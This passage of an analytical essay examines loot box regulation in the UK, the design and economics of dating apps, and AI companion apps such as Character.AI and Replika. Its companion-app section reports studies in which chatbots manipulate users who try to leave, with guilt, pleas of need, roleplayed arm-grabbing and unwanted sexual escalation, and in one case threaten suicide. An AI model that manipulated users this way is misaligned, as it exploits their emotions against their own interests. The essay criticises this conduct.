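Xiao and Lund, in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (2025), did so for three of the principles. Companies had to stop anyone under 18 from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge, tell players that a game contains loot boxes before they download it, and disclose the odds of each reward. Xiao and Lund sampled the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July 2024, when the year ended. They played each game for an hour, claiming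 to be 17 whenever they were prompted for an age.

| | January 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Games with paid loot boxes | 83 | 81 |
| Asked for a parent's consent to a loot box purchase | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosed loot boxes on the App Store page | 8 (9.6%) | 19 (23.5%) |
| Disclosed odds for at least one box | 49 (59.0%) | 51 (63.0%) |
| Disclosed odds for every box found | 11 (13.3%) | 7 (8.6%) |

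Xiao and Lund had decided in advance that anything below 80% would be inadequate. Even the games that met the rules often put their disclosures where few players would notice them. Every App Store disclosure was in a part of the description that appeared only after the reader tapped "more". In July, only ten games gave odds for any box in a reasonably prominent place.

The rise from 8 disclosures to 19 is the only clear improvement, and the code may not have caused it. All 19 games had appeared in earlier studies of loot boxes, and none of the 13 games studied for the first time disclosed anything. Xiao had also complained to regulators in other countries, which led to at least some of the changes.

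The finding on parental consent is more open to dispute. Ten of the July games turned away players who said they were 17, although most of these players could give a different age. If all ten games count as complying, the compliance rate rises from zero to 12.5%. Ukie also objected that the test ignored phones' built-in controls, such as Apple's Ask to Buy, which lets parents approve a child's purchases. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *UK gaming sector pushes back against study criticizing loot box use* that Ukie rejected the study when it came out and had raised its concerns with the government.

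Ukie is right that a result of zero does not mean parents were powerless. But with Ask to Buy, a parent approves the purchase of gems and gets no further request when the child spends them on loot boxes. In many cases, parents also have to switch it on. These controls existed long before the code, so if they were enough to satisfy the first principle, that principle would have added nothing.

### Why nobody enforced the code

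In June 2024 Xiao and Lund sent the government and Ukie a list of the games breaking the disclosure rules, with screenshots. All 81 were still on the App Store after the July deadline. Of the 72 that had not disclosed their loot boxes and still had them, 11 now disclosed them. None of the 70 that had failed to give full odds had corrected this.

According to the Royal Society's summary of the study, Ukie had promised that offenders would face removal from app stores and, in some cases, severe fines. But Ukie can't remove games or impose fines itself. App stores can remove games that break the stores' own rules, which require companies to disclose odds but not to ask for a parent's consent. Age-rating bodies can insist on a loot box warning for new games, but they exempt some older ones. The Advertising Standards Authority, another industry regulator, punishes companies mainly by publishing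 criticism of them.

Apple could enforce the rule on odds but had not done so consistently before. In 2021, 36% of top-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes did not disclose the odds as Apple required, apparently without penalty. Disclosing odds might put some buyers off, which would also reduce Apple's commission.

Two games, EA Sports FC 24 Companion and F1 Clash, satisfied both disclosure rules before and after the deadline. Their makers, EA and Hutch, belonged to the group that helped design the code. The advertising regulator had also publicly criticised both companies for failing to disclose loot boxes, so even this mild penalty may have had some effect.

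Competition explains only part of this. Adding a line to an App Store description takes a few minutes, and a line that most people never see is unlikely to drive players to a rival. Companies that ignored this rule probably did so because breaking it had no consequences. Nobody enforced the parental consent rule either, but following it would put a company at a disadvantage. Some teenagers would not ask and others would be refused, so the first company to introduce a real check would lose sales while its competitors kept theirs.

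The companies were also unlikely to lose their position quickly. Of the 41 games with loot boxes in the top 50 in January, 40 were still in the top 100 in July. Xiao and Lund therefore argue that new rules should apply to existing games too. If older games are exempt, new games face stricter rules than the games that already dominate the market.

### A second attempt in the UK

In December 2026 the UK government accepted that the code had not been fully effective. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had commissioned a separate evaluation, which found that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes and that a third of parents lacked even a basic understanding of them (DCMS, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026).

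The 45% figure is probably too high for loot boxes alone. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) explains that the figure includes pupils who had bought premium currency, which they could have spent on items with no random element. The figure comes from 2,493 pupils aged 11 to 17, whom researchers reached through schools, and the sample was not representative.

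The evaluation also examined 20 popular games, 13 of which had paid loot boxes. Only two of the eight mobile games in that group gave odds for every box the researchers found. This is consistent with Xiao and Lund's result, but eight games are too few to show whether companies have improved. The two findings are also not fully independent, because Xiao was a paid consultant to the firm that ran the evaluation.

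Ukie has agreed to lead a new plan for better age checks, clearer information, greater awareness of the risks and regular reporting. According to *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026), the plan is due in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow. The previous government made a similar threat in 2022.

Age ratings may have more effect, because they change what companies can gain from loot boxes. Since June 2026, PEGI, the European ratings body, has given a 16 rating to new games that sell random items. In October it began applying the same rule to existing games, including EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go, as VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reports. A publisher that wants to reach younger children now has a commercial reason to leave loot boxes out, provided parents and app stores take the ratings seriously.

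On 11 November, the European Commission proposed to stop games from selling loot boxes to anyone under 18 (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). The European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on the proposal, and the industry is contesting which games it would cover.

### Games that gave up loot boxes

Some companies have dropped loot boxes even though no law required it. The best-known case is Star Wars Battlefront II, which EA released in November 2017. Its loot boxes contained items that made players stronger, so those who paid could gain an advantage. After a public outcry, EA turned off all in-game purchases just before the game's worldwide launch. When it brought them back in 2018, it sold only items that changed how characters looked, and players could see what they were buying.

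EA told investors that switching off the purchases would not materially affect its results for the year. Battlefront II sold about 9 million copies by the end of 2017, against a forecast of 10 million, but the shortfall is weak evidence of what restraint cost EA, because players were angry about the loot boxes and the feature itself may have reduced sales. If so, the case fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that competition can strengthen ethics when a harmful choice repels customers.

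EA did not apply the same restraint to its sports games. Their Ultimate Team mode sells packs of random players that people use to build a team. The mode brought in $1.62 billion in the financial year to March 2021, including other purchases, up from $1.37 billion two years earlier. This revenue shows why a company might give up loot boxes in one game and defend them in another. Battlefront's buyers had paid full price and were ready to complain, while fans of a football game with official teams and players had fewer alternatives.

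In December 2019, Psyonix replaced the paid random crates in its car-football game Rocket League with "blueprints", which show players the exact item before they pay. Players protested about the prices, and Psyonix cut them within days. The fixed prices showed players how much a rare item cost, which the crates had hidden.

Blizzard removed paid loot boxes from Overwatch when it launched Overwatch 2 in October 2022. It replaced them with a fixed-price shop and a battle pass, which players buy for a season to unlock rewards as they play. Loot boxes returned in February 2025, but players mainly earned them through play. Blizzard also made the game free in 2022, so comparing revenue before and after cannot isolate the effect of dropping loot boxes. The same problem applies to Rocket League, which became free in 2020.

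A game can make a lot of money without loot boxes. Fortnite's main mode relies on a shop and a battle pass, and the game brought in more than $9 billion across 2018 and 2019, according to court documents from its maker's lawsuit against Apple. Xiao and Lund also found no loot boxes in 19 of the UK's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in July 2024, though the true number could be lower because some of those games may have offered them only after the first hour of play. Fortnite is a less useful guide for a smaller game that depends on a few heavy spenders.

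The replacements remove one clear source of harm. In the earlier example, a player who wants the costume might spend £200 or more on boxes without getting it. If the shop sells it for £20, that player can lose no more than £20 on it. A fixed price also removes the thrill of the draw, the part of a loot box most like gambling.

A battle pass still puts pressure on players because it sets a deadline. Someone who has paid may play more than they want to so they can collect the rewards before the season ends, which replaces a risk of overspending with a risk of overuse. The fear of missing out that GambleAware's interviewees described applies equally to a costume that will leave the shop tomorrow. Fixed prices do not guarantee fair treatment either. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission claims that confusing button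 layouts had led players, including children, to buy things they did not want.

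## Dating apps and the promise to be deleted

Many people join a dating app hoping to stop using it, whereas players can enjoy a game for years. Features that prolong use of a dating app work against that goal, so an app that finds people partners sooner has an obvious selling point. Hinge has advertised itself since 2019 as "designed to be deleted", and it has grown quickly while Tinder, the app that made swiping popular, has lost users.

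### What a successful match costs an app

When two subscribers become a couple and cancel, the app loses two customers at once. In late 2025 Tinder earned $17.63 a month from each paying user, according to the earnings-call transcript on Intrinsic Alpha, an investors' website. If both people would otherwise have paid for another six months, their match costs the app about $212 in revenue. But couples also tell their friends how they met, and if that brings in two new subscribers who each stay six months, the app recovers the $212.

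The same trade-off applies to the app as a whole. If 100,000 people subscribe each month and stay for six months on average, the app has 600,000 subscribers at any time. If better matching shortens the average stay to five months, it must also attract 20% more new subscribers, or 120,000 a month, for the app to stay the same size.

That depends on whether people can tell which app works, which is hard to judge. Someone who is still single after three months does not know whether to blame the app, the choice of people nearby or bad luck. Very poor matching would also lose money, because disappointed users give up or turn to a rival, so the most profitable users are those who are still single but remain hopeful.

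This conflict can affect a company's product even if the company doesn't deliberately hide good matches. If the company tests each change by counting cancellations, a change that helps people find partners can look like a failure.

### How swiping spread

Tinder launched in 2012 and soon became known for swiping. Users see one profile at a time and swipe right if they like it or left if they don't. Two people can exchange messages only if both have swiped right. Each decision takes a second or two, and any right swipe might produce a match, which gives the app some of the appeal of a slot machine. But the format also spares people messages from strangers who don't interest them, and it doesn't reveal who rejected them.

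Whitney Wolfe Herd, a Tinder co-founder, left the company and launched Bumble in 2014. Bumble kept swiping but let only women send the first message in matches between men and women. In 2018 Match Group, which owns Tinder, sued Bumble for infringing its patent and trademark rights over swiping. Bumble denied the claims, and the companies settled in 2020.

This history explains where Bumble got the idea, but it is weak evidence of competitive erosion. A new company that copies a convenient and popular design has not given up any restraint. Showing erosion would require evidence that Bumble's founders thought swiping was harmful and adopted it anyway because they feared losing users to Tinder.

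Hinge used swiping too, but dropped it in October 2016. Its founder, Justin McLeod, has traced the decision partly to a 2015 Vanity Fair article that described a "dating apocalypse" of casual encounters through apps. Hinge introduced longer profiles with several photos and written answers to questions. Users had to pick a photo or answer to like or comment on, which took more thought than a swipe.

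Hinge was then a small independent company with little chance of beating Tinder at swiping. Dropping swiping helped it stand out, so a strong rival seems to have encouraged restraint. TikTok's success had the opposite effect on Meta, which copied TikTok's main feature.

### The lawsuit against Match Group

On 14 February 2024, a group of users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in a California federal court, claiming that the company deliberately filled its apps with addictive features that encourage compulsive use (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). The complaint covered Tinder, Hinge and a smaller app, The League. It described a "perpetual pay-to-play loop" (MLex, *Litigation alleging dating apps have addictive design*) and objected to notifications, game-like rewards and paid upgrades that promise more matches.

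The users also challenged Hinge's slogan. Syracuse Law Review's *Designed to be Deleted, or Designed to be Repeated?* discusses their claim that Match Group's marketing was false advertising. A company that advertises its restraint therefore takes on a legal risk that Tinder avoids by making no such promise.

Match Group called the lawsuit ridiculous and said its business did not depend on advertising or engagement metrics. The company is largely right about advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, $840 million of its $853 million in revenue came directly from users, according to Match Group's *Tinder Y/Y DAU and MAU Trends Improve as Turnaround Gains Momentum* (2026). An extra hour of swiping earns the company little by itself, whereas Meta can show more advertisements when people spend an extra hour on its apps. But Match Group earns more when a user stays single and renews a subscription.

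In April 2024 the company told the court that the claims were "preposterous" and that the users had agreed to arbitration when they signed up, Law360's *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc* (2024) reports. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The users argued that the agreement was void and "unconscionable", but in December 2024 a federal judge ruled that they had to arbitrate their claims individually, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). The court case was over by December 2025, MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reports. No court decided whether the apps were addictive or the advertising false.

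Other dating apps have similar protection. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Swiping Right to Arbitration* (2025) found that almost all the apps it examined had terms requiring individual arbitration and ruling out class actions. The French app Happn was an exception. Few people would go to arbitration over a $200 subscription unless lawyers filed thousands of claims together. A dating company that adds an addictive feature therefore faces a much smaller expected penalty than Meta does.

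### How limiting choice can win customers

eHarmony charged on average 25% more than Match.com, even though it let its members view and contact only a few people while Match.com let them browse freely. This went against the standard advice from economists, which, as Halaburda and Piskorski (2010) explained in *When Should a Platform Give People Fewer Choices*, was to have as many members as possible and let them all contact each other.

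Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım (2017) offer an explanation in *Competing by Restricting Choice*. Seeing more people improves your chance of finding someone you like, but those people also have more choice and are less likely to pick you. In their model, each person meets *N* candidates and can choose at most one, and two people become a couple only if they choose each other. Each candidate is equally likely to choose any one of the *N* people they meet or nobody, so the chance that they choose you is 1/(*N* + 1).

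Suppose people rate each candidate from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and also put a value on staying single. One site introduces each member to one candidate, and another introduces each member to four. The table shows how well off a member can expect to be.

| Value of staying single | One candidate | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 |
| 50 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| 80 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

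For someone who would hate to stay single, a lone candidate is worth 50 on average and accepts half the time, for an expected value of 25. The best of four candidates is worth 80 on average but accepts only 20% of the time, for an expected value of 16. Someone who values single life at 80 has a 20% chance of preferring a lone candidate to staying single, but a 59% chance of preferring at least one of four. Having four candidates therefore raises their chance of ending up in a couple from 10% to about 12%, even with the lower acceptance rate.

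When people can choose between the two sites, those who most want a partner tend to join the one with less choice. Suppose everyone who values single life below 50 joins this restricted site and everyone else joins the other. The chance of acceptance on the restricted site rises from 50% to 75%, because its members are less inclined to stay single. On the other site it falls from 20% to about 15%. Someone who values single life at 50 can expect 59.4 on the restricted site and 54.7 on the other, so they would pay up to 4.7 more to join the restricted one.

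The restricted site works partly because it charges more. A person who values single life at 80 would gain only about 0.5 by joining it at no extra cost, so a charge of 4.7 keeps them out. The remaining members benefit because the people they meet are more likely to say yes. Halaburda and colleagues prove that two competing sites can both make a profit in this way, with the more restrictive one charging more.

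The model relies on people having different tastes. If everyone agreed on who was attractive, and the most attractive people were also the happiest alone, the number of candidates would make no difference. Simulations by Halaburda and colleagues show that the result still holds when people agree only partly. The result also requires the site to limit choice on both sides, since members benefit when the people they meet have fewer options.

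This explains how an app that limits choice can attract customers without better matching software. It does not resolve the conflict over successful matches, because everyone in the model pays once and dates once, so a site cannot earn more by keeping its members single for another month.

### The limits Hinge kept and the upgrades it sold

Hinge lets non-paying users send only a handful of likes a day. This resembles the limits in the model, although Hinge restricts how many people users can approach, while eHarmony restricted how many they could see. When likes are scarce, each one is stronger evidence of the sender's interest. Since 2024 Hinge has also stopped people with too many unanswered messages from making new matches until they reply or end some of those conversations.

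However, Hinge lets users pay to avoid the first limit. Subscribers can send unlimited likes and see all the likes they have received at once, and a more expensive subscription gives their likes priority. Users can also buy Boosts, which show their profile to more people for a short time, and Roses, which are likes that appear ahead of ordinary ones. Hinge puts some of its most popular profiles in a separate section where users can approach them only with a Rose. Users get one free Rose a week and must pay for more.

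In the model, customers pay for a site that limits everyone's choice, whereas Hinge's customers pay to escape a limit that still applies to others. Someone who buys unlimited likes benefits from the restrictions on everyone else but makes their own likes less meaningful. Boosts and priority likes help one user largely by pushing others down the queue, so if everyone bought them, nobody would gain an advantage, but Hinge would still get the money.

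The daily limit on likes could therefore be design restraint or a way to sell subscriptions. The limit on unanswered messages is better evidence of restraint, since users can lift it without paying, by replying or closing a chat. But it can also make the app more useful, and so more profitable.

### Hinge's growth compared with Tinder's

Hinge's revenue rose from $196.5 million in 2021 to $690.9 million in 2025, according to company filings collected by OpenCapital. By mid-2026, Hinge was earning more in three months than it had in all of 2021. The next table compares the two apps in the second quarter of 2026, using revenue figures from Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) and user figures from Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Reports Improving Tinder Engagement, Hinge Growth* (2026).

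| Second quarter of 2026 | Tinder | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from users | $457.5 million | $203.5 million |
| Change in revenue from a year earlier | −1% | +22% |
| Change in users from a year earlier | −4% (daily) | +13% (monthly) |

At these rates, Hinge's revenue would overtake Tinder's in about four years. Traderzeitung's *Match Group* (2026) reports that Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, also expects Hinge to become the larger app in the long run. But Hinge's revenue growth is already slowing from the 28% that Quartz (2026) reports for the first quarter.

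It is unclear how many people left Tinder for Hinge. *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, 2026) reports that Tinder's paying users fell 5% over the year to 8.5 million, a loss of about 450,000. Tinder's revenue fell by only about $5 million because it earned more from each remaining customer. At Tinder's current prices, the 450,000 would have brought in about $24 million in the quarter. If they had all moved to Hinge and spent the same amount there, they would account for about two-thirds of Hinge's extra $37 million in revenue. Some of them probably found a partner, joined another app or gave up on dating apps.

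Hinge has also been launching in new countries, where it can find first-time users without taking anyone from Tinder. Some of its success also comes from charging more, since its revenue grew faster than its number of users and it earned about 8% more per user than a year earlier.

These figures don't measure how many users found a partner. Growth might come from users recommending an app that works well, but it could also come from good advertising, even if the app works badly. Hinge's growth is strong evidence that people want an app that promises to help them leave, but much weaker evidence that Hinge keeps that promise.

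Tinder has begun to pay more attention to what its users want. Umoh reports that when Rascoff asked employees what success looked like, many of those who answered mentioned the profit targets Match Group had given investors. Rascoff introduced a measure called "sparks", which counts conversations in which each person sends at least six messages. Tinder found that these conversations were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet.

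Sparks reflect users' goals better than quarterly profit does, but they still measure activity inside the app. A pair who chat for weeks but never meet would count, even though a pair who swap phone numbers after three messages would not. Rascoff says matches have risen 14% and more users now have conversations long enough to count. Tinder is still losing users, which he blames on a lack of innovation, saying that it had "rested on its laurels for a long time".

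### Both apps have the same owner

Match Group first invested in Hinge in 2017 and owned all of it by 2019. Hinge had already dropped swiping while it was an independent company trying to compete with Tinder. That decision is the clearest sign in the dating market that competition can encourage restraint. Hinge added many of its paid upgrades, including Roses, after the takeover.

Because Match Group owns both Tinder and Hinge, it loses fewer customers when users leave one app for the other. If 100 subscribers leave Tinder and 60 join Hinge, Match Group loses only 40 customers, while an independent Tinder would lose all 100. The company also has a reason to keep the apps different, so that Hinge attracts people who want a relationship and Tinder those who want more choice. Halaburda and colleagues' model includes two such groups of customers, and one owner could serve both.

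Hinge's success has not yet produced lasting growth for Match Group as a whole. Total revenue rose 4% in the first quarter of 2026, as Quartz reported, but fell 1% in the second. Hinge's gain that quarter roughly equalled the losses at the group's smaller apps, which include the video-chat app Azar. Total revenue then fell 2.5% in the third quarter, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). Match Group therefore has a reason to earn more from Hinge, its one fast-growing app, whatever its rivals do.

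The similarities between the two apps are therefore poor evidence of competitive erosion. Tinder sold Boosts and a special kind of like before Hinge did, so Match Group may have used the same sales methods in both. By Ichihashi and Kim's reasoning, the takeover should have made both apps less addictive, but Hinge added more ways to spend money. These additions fit the market-power view somewhat better, but paid upgrades are not the same as addictive design, and Hinge might have added them even if it had stayed independent, once it had enough users to sell them to.

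Bumble is a better test than Tinder because Match Group does not own it. When a subscriber leaves Bumble for Hinge, Bumble loses all the revenue, so it has a stronger reason than Tinder to copy whatever makes Hinge attractive. If Bumble copied Hinge's longer profiles and limits on unanswered messages, and not only the upgrades, Roses and Boosts, that would suggest that competition was spreading restraint.

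## AI companion apps that restricted their chatbots

AI companion apps are chatbots built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user. The character may play a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. A dating app loses two customers when they become a couple, but a companion app avoids this problem because the relationship it sells is with the product itself.

Two of the best-known companies in this market have restricted their chatbots. Replika removed erotic roleplay in early 2023 and restored it for existing users within two months. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later, but the ban did not cause most of its losses.

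### How the apps encourage attachment

A companion app combines a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, with a description of the character and a record of what the user has said. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) also describes a layer of cues that make the character seem human. Court documents from 2024 list typing indicators, pauses and the occasional "um" in Character.AI's chatbots. These cues make it easier to forget that no person is typing, but they don't improve the answers.

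A chatbot's memory makes people feel understood and encourages them to keep using it, according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). This is hard to call harmful in itself, since someone who talks to the same character every day has good reason to want it to remember yesterday's conversation. But memory also makes leaving harder, because a rival's chatbot has no record of the user at first.

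Some apps also start conversations. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how Character.AI emails users messages from characters they have not yet talked to. These emails work like Instagram notifications, but appear to come from someone who wants to meet the user.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The chatbots coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship, sometimes with unwanted sexual messages. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study shows that such messages occur, but a sample of 16 volunteers can't establish how common they are.

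The evidence on harm is mixed. Several studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness, but Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which the relationship took time and energy away from other people for some groups.

### Appeals to stay when a user says goodbye

Users often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and classified the replies.

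PolyBuzz's characters made an emotional appeal in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, made no such appeals. It promotes mental well-being and belongs to a company with a legal duty to consider the public benefit.

To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five appeals, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

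| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in roleplay | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protest at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
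| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

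Competition should discourage the clingiest appeals, because they make people want to quit. It protects users much less from the hint, which kept people longest. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but it made them no more inclined to leave the app. In this respect they resemble Banchio and colleagues' naive users, who ignore such harm, so an app would win few customers by leaving the hint out.

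The experiment measured about an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot, and participants said what they would do without having to act on it. A third experiment found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it does not require a long acquaintance. The effect could be larger or smaller for someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

It is also unclear whether the companies wanted these appeals. A language model can learn clinginess from fiction in its training data, and users write most of Character.AI's characters. But Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid the appeals, so leaving them in is at least partly a choice.

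### Character.AI and its teenage users

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and it opened to the public the following year. Its users skew young. According to Sherwood News, 52% of its US web visitors in the autumn of 2025 were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share. The data included no separate figure for visitors under 18.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports better figures on minors, taken from a notice that state attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy case. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, and more than 2.1 million of these, about 10%, gave an age under 18. The states believe the company misclassified many other minors as adults because it did not check ages adequately. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the characters, some of them from children's programmes such as Paw Patrol and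 Sesame Street, put engagement ahead of children's well-being.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Other families sued too. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle several of these cases, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. As a result, no jury in those cases decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

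On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators, according to MEXC. A day earlier, a group of US senators had proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. Like Instagram's break reminders, this restriction came after legal pressure, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done without that pressure.

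The restriction was also incomplete. The attorneys general pointed out that it covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, and that it did not apply to Stories, another feature with the same characters.

### Where the teenagers went

Some teenagers immediately looked for a replacement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and small developers trying to recruit them. Users of one small app, Seewa.AI, could upload photos, about a third of which were tagged "intimate". Its operator said his moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material.

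Adults and teenagers had been comparing companion apps for years. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit forums, found discussions of alternatives in communities for both Replika and Character.AI, including one called CharacterAIrunaways. One user had tried Chai, found the first character disturbing and asked for something else. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) looked at posts about moving from Character.AI to named rivals and at tools users had built to help each other move. These tools make losing a chatbot's memory less of an obstacle to leaving.

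Users had other apps to move to. Surfshark reports that PolyBuzz and Character.AI each had more than 50 million downloads. At the rates De Freitas and colleagues measured, someone who moved from Character.AI to PolyBuzz would see appeals to stay about twice as often.

None of this measures how many teenagers switched to other apps. Sales figures don't either, although they show a growing market. According to Rijo's explainer, consumers spent $82 million on all companion apps in the first half of 2025 and $162.8 million on romantic and adult apps alone a year later. But spending had already been rising by 64% a year, and teenagers who chatted for free would barely affect the total. Many may have stayed on Character.AI, since they could do so by giving a false age.

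How much time teenagers move to rival apps matters because those apps may be more harmful. Suppose an hour on a small, unmoderated app does three times as much harm as an hour on Character.AI. The restriction then reduces total harm only if less than a third of the hours Character.AI loses move to such apps. Researchers could estimate that share by tracking phone use in a sample of teenagers before and after 25 November 2025, much as John List did with people who cut back on Instagram.

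### What bankrupted Character.AI

On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a bankrupt business keep operating under court supervision. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The filings contain enough figures to compare these causes.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, which the news site 404 Media had obtained. Computing cost Character.AI $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

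Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in early 2025 and was earning about $30 million a year that summer, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That is about 13 cents per user each month, while computing cost about 50 cents per user. Most of the revenue came from a $9.99 monthly subscription, so at most 250,000 people, or just over 1% of users, subscribed.

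For a company in this position, more engagement can increase losses, because free users' extra hours add to computing costs. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which gave it more to gain from heavy use. It also switched to cheaper models. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, calls this enshittification. Belleflamme described the same decline in quality on dominant platforms, but Character.AI was far from dominant and needed the money to survive.

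The company was already considering a sale before it restricted teenagers. From January to August 2026, it spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff. Even with its best month's revenue every month and no legal costs, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. Legal costs added to the losses, and the lawsuits may have scared off investors who could have funded the company for longer. But Koebler reports that the business was unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

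Running costs have troubled other companion apps too. In April 2026 the Chinese companion app EVE had to suspend its service the day after its launch because it lacked computing power, according to DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？*.

DoNews, citing Reuters, reports that Character.AI had about 12 million users by the time of the filing, which would be a 40% fall from the earlier 20 million. The states' notice still listed more than 20 million, but that figure may be out of date. If 10% of the earlier 20 million users were minors, the restriction could explain at most 2 million of the 8 million lost users. Advertisements and weaker models could explain many of the rest.

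The restriction probably had a small direct cost. If minors had brought in 10% of the best month's revenue, losing them all would have cost the company about $0.5 million a month, compared with the $8–9 million a month it was already losing. If their share was 30%, the cost would have been $1.6 million a month. But the company also no longer had to pay for minors' chats, so the restriction may have saved money overall.

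Character.AI kept its restriction on teenagers through months of heavy losses. It was losing users and running out of cash, so it had a strong reason to win teenagers back, but they rarely paid and their families could sue.

### What the buyer can change

On 2 December 2026 Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its app and brand with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)), including $24.7 million in cash (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney will separately pay $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.ai's technology. A court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

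*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the winning bidder belongs to Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm whose name a judge forced Character.AI to reveal. The accounts of under-18s will not transfer, and the buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards.

However, the attorneys general warned that the restriction on teenagers was voluntary and that a buyer could undo it. They set nine conditions for a sale, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. The buyer may have its own reasons to keep the restriction, since readmitting teenagers would bring back the legal risk along with users who mostly don't pay. It has less reason to stop chatbots from urging adults to stay, because it must earn more from each adult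 user.

### Replika's restriction and reversal

Replika had restricted a different group, paying adults. In February 2023 its owner, Luka, stopped the chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to minors and a lack of age checks. Eugenia Kuyda, the company's founder, said Replika had never promised adult content. A former head of AI at the company disagreed, saying it had relied on such content to sell subscriptions.

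De Freitas and colleagues describe users' reactions as similar to grief. Many said that their companion's whole personality had changed, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Luka let users return to the older version, but only if they had joined before 1 February. In June it launched Blush, a separate app for romance.

By then, some users had moved to smaller apps such as Soulmate, which allowed erotic roleplay, but no reliable figures show how many. Soulmate closed in September 2023, so it did not gain much in the long run.

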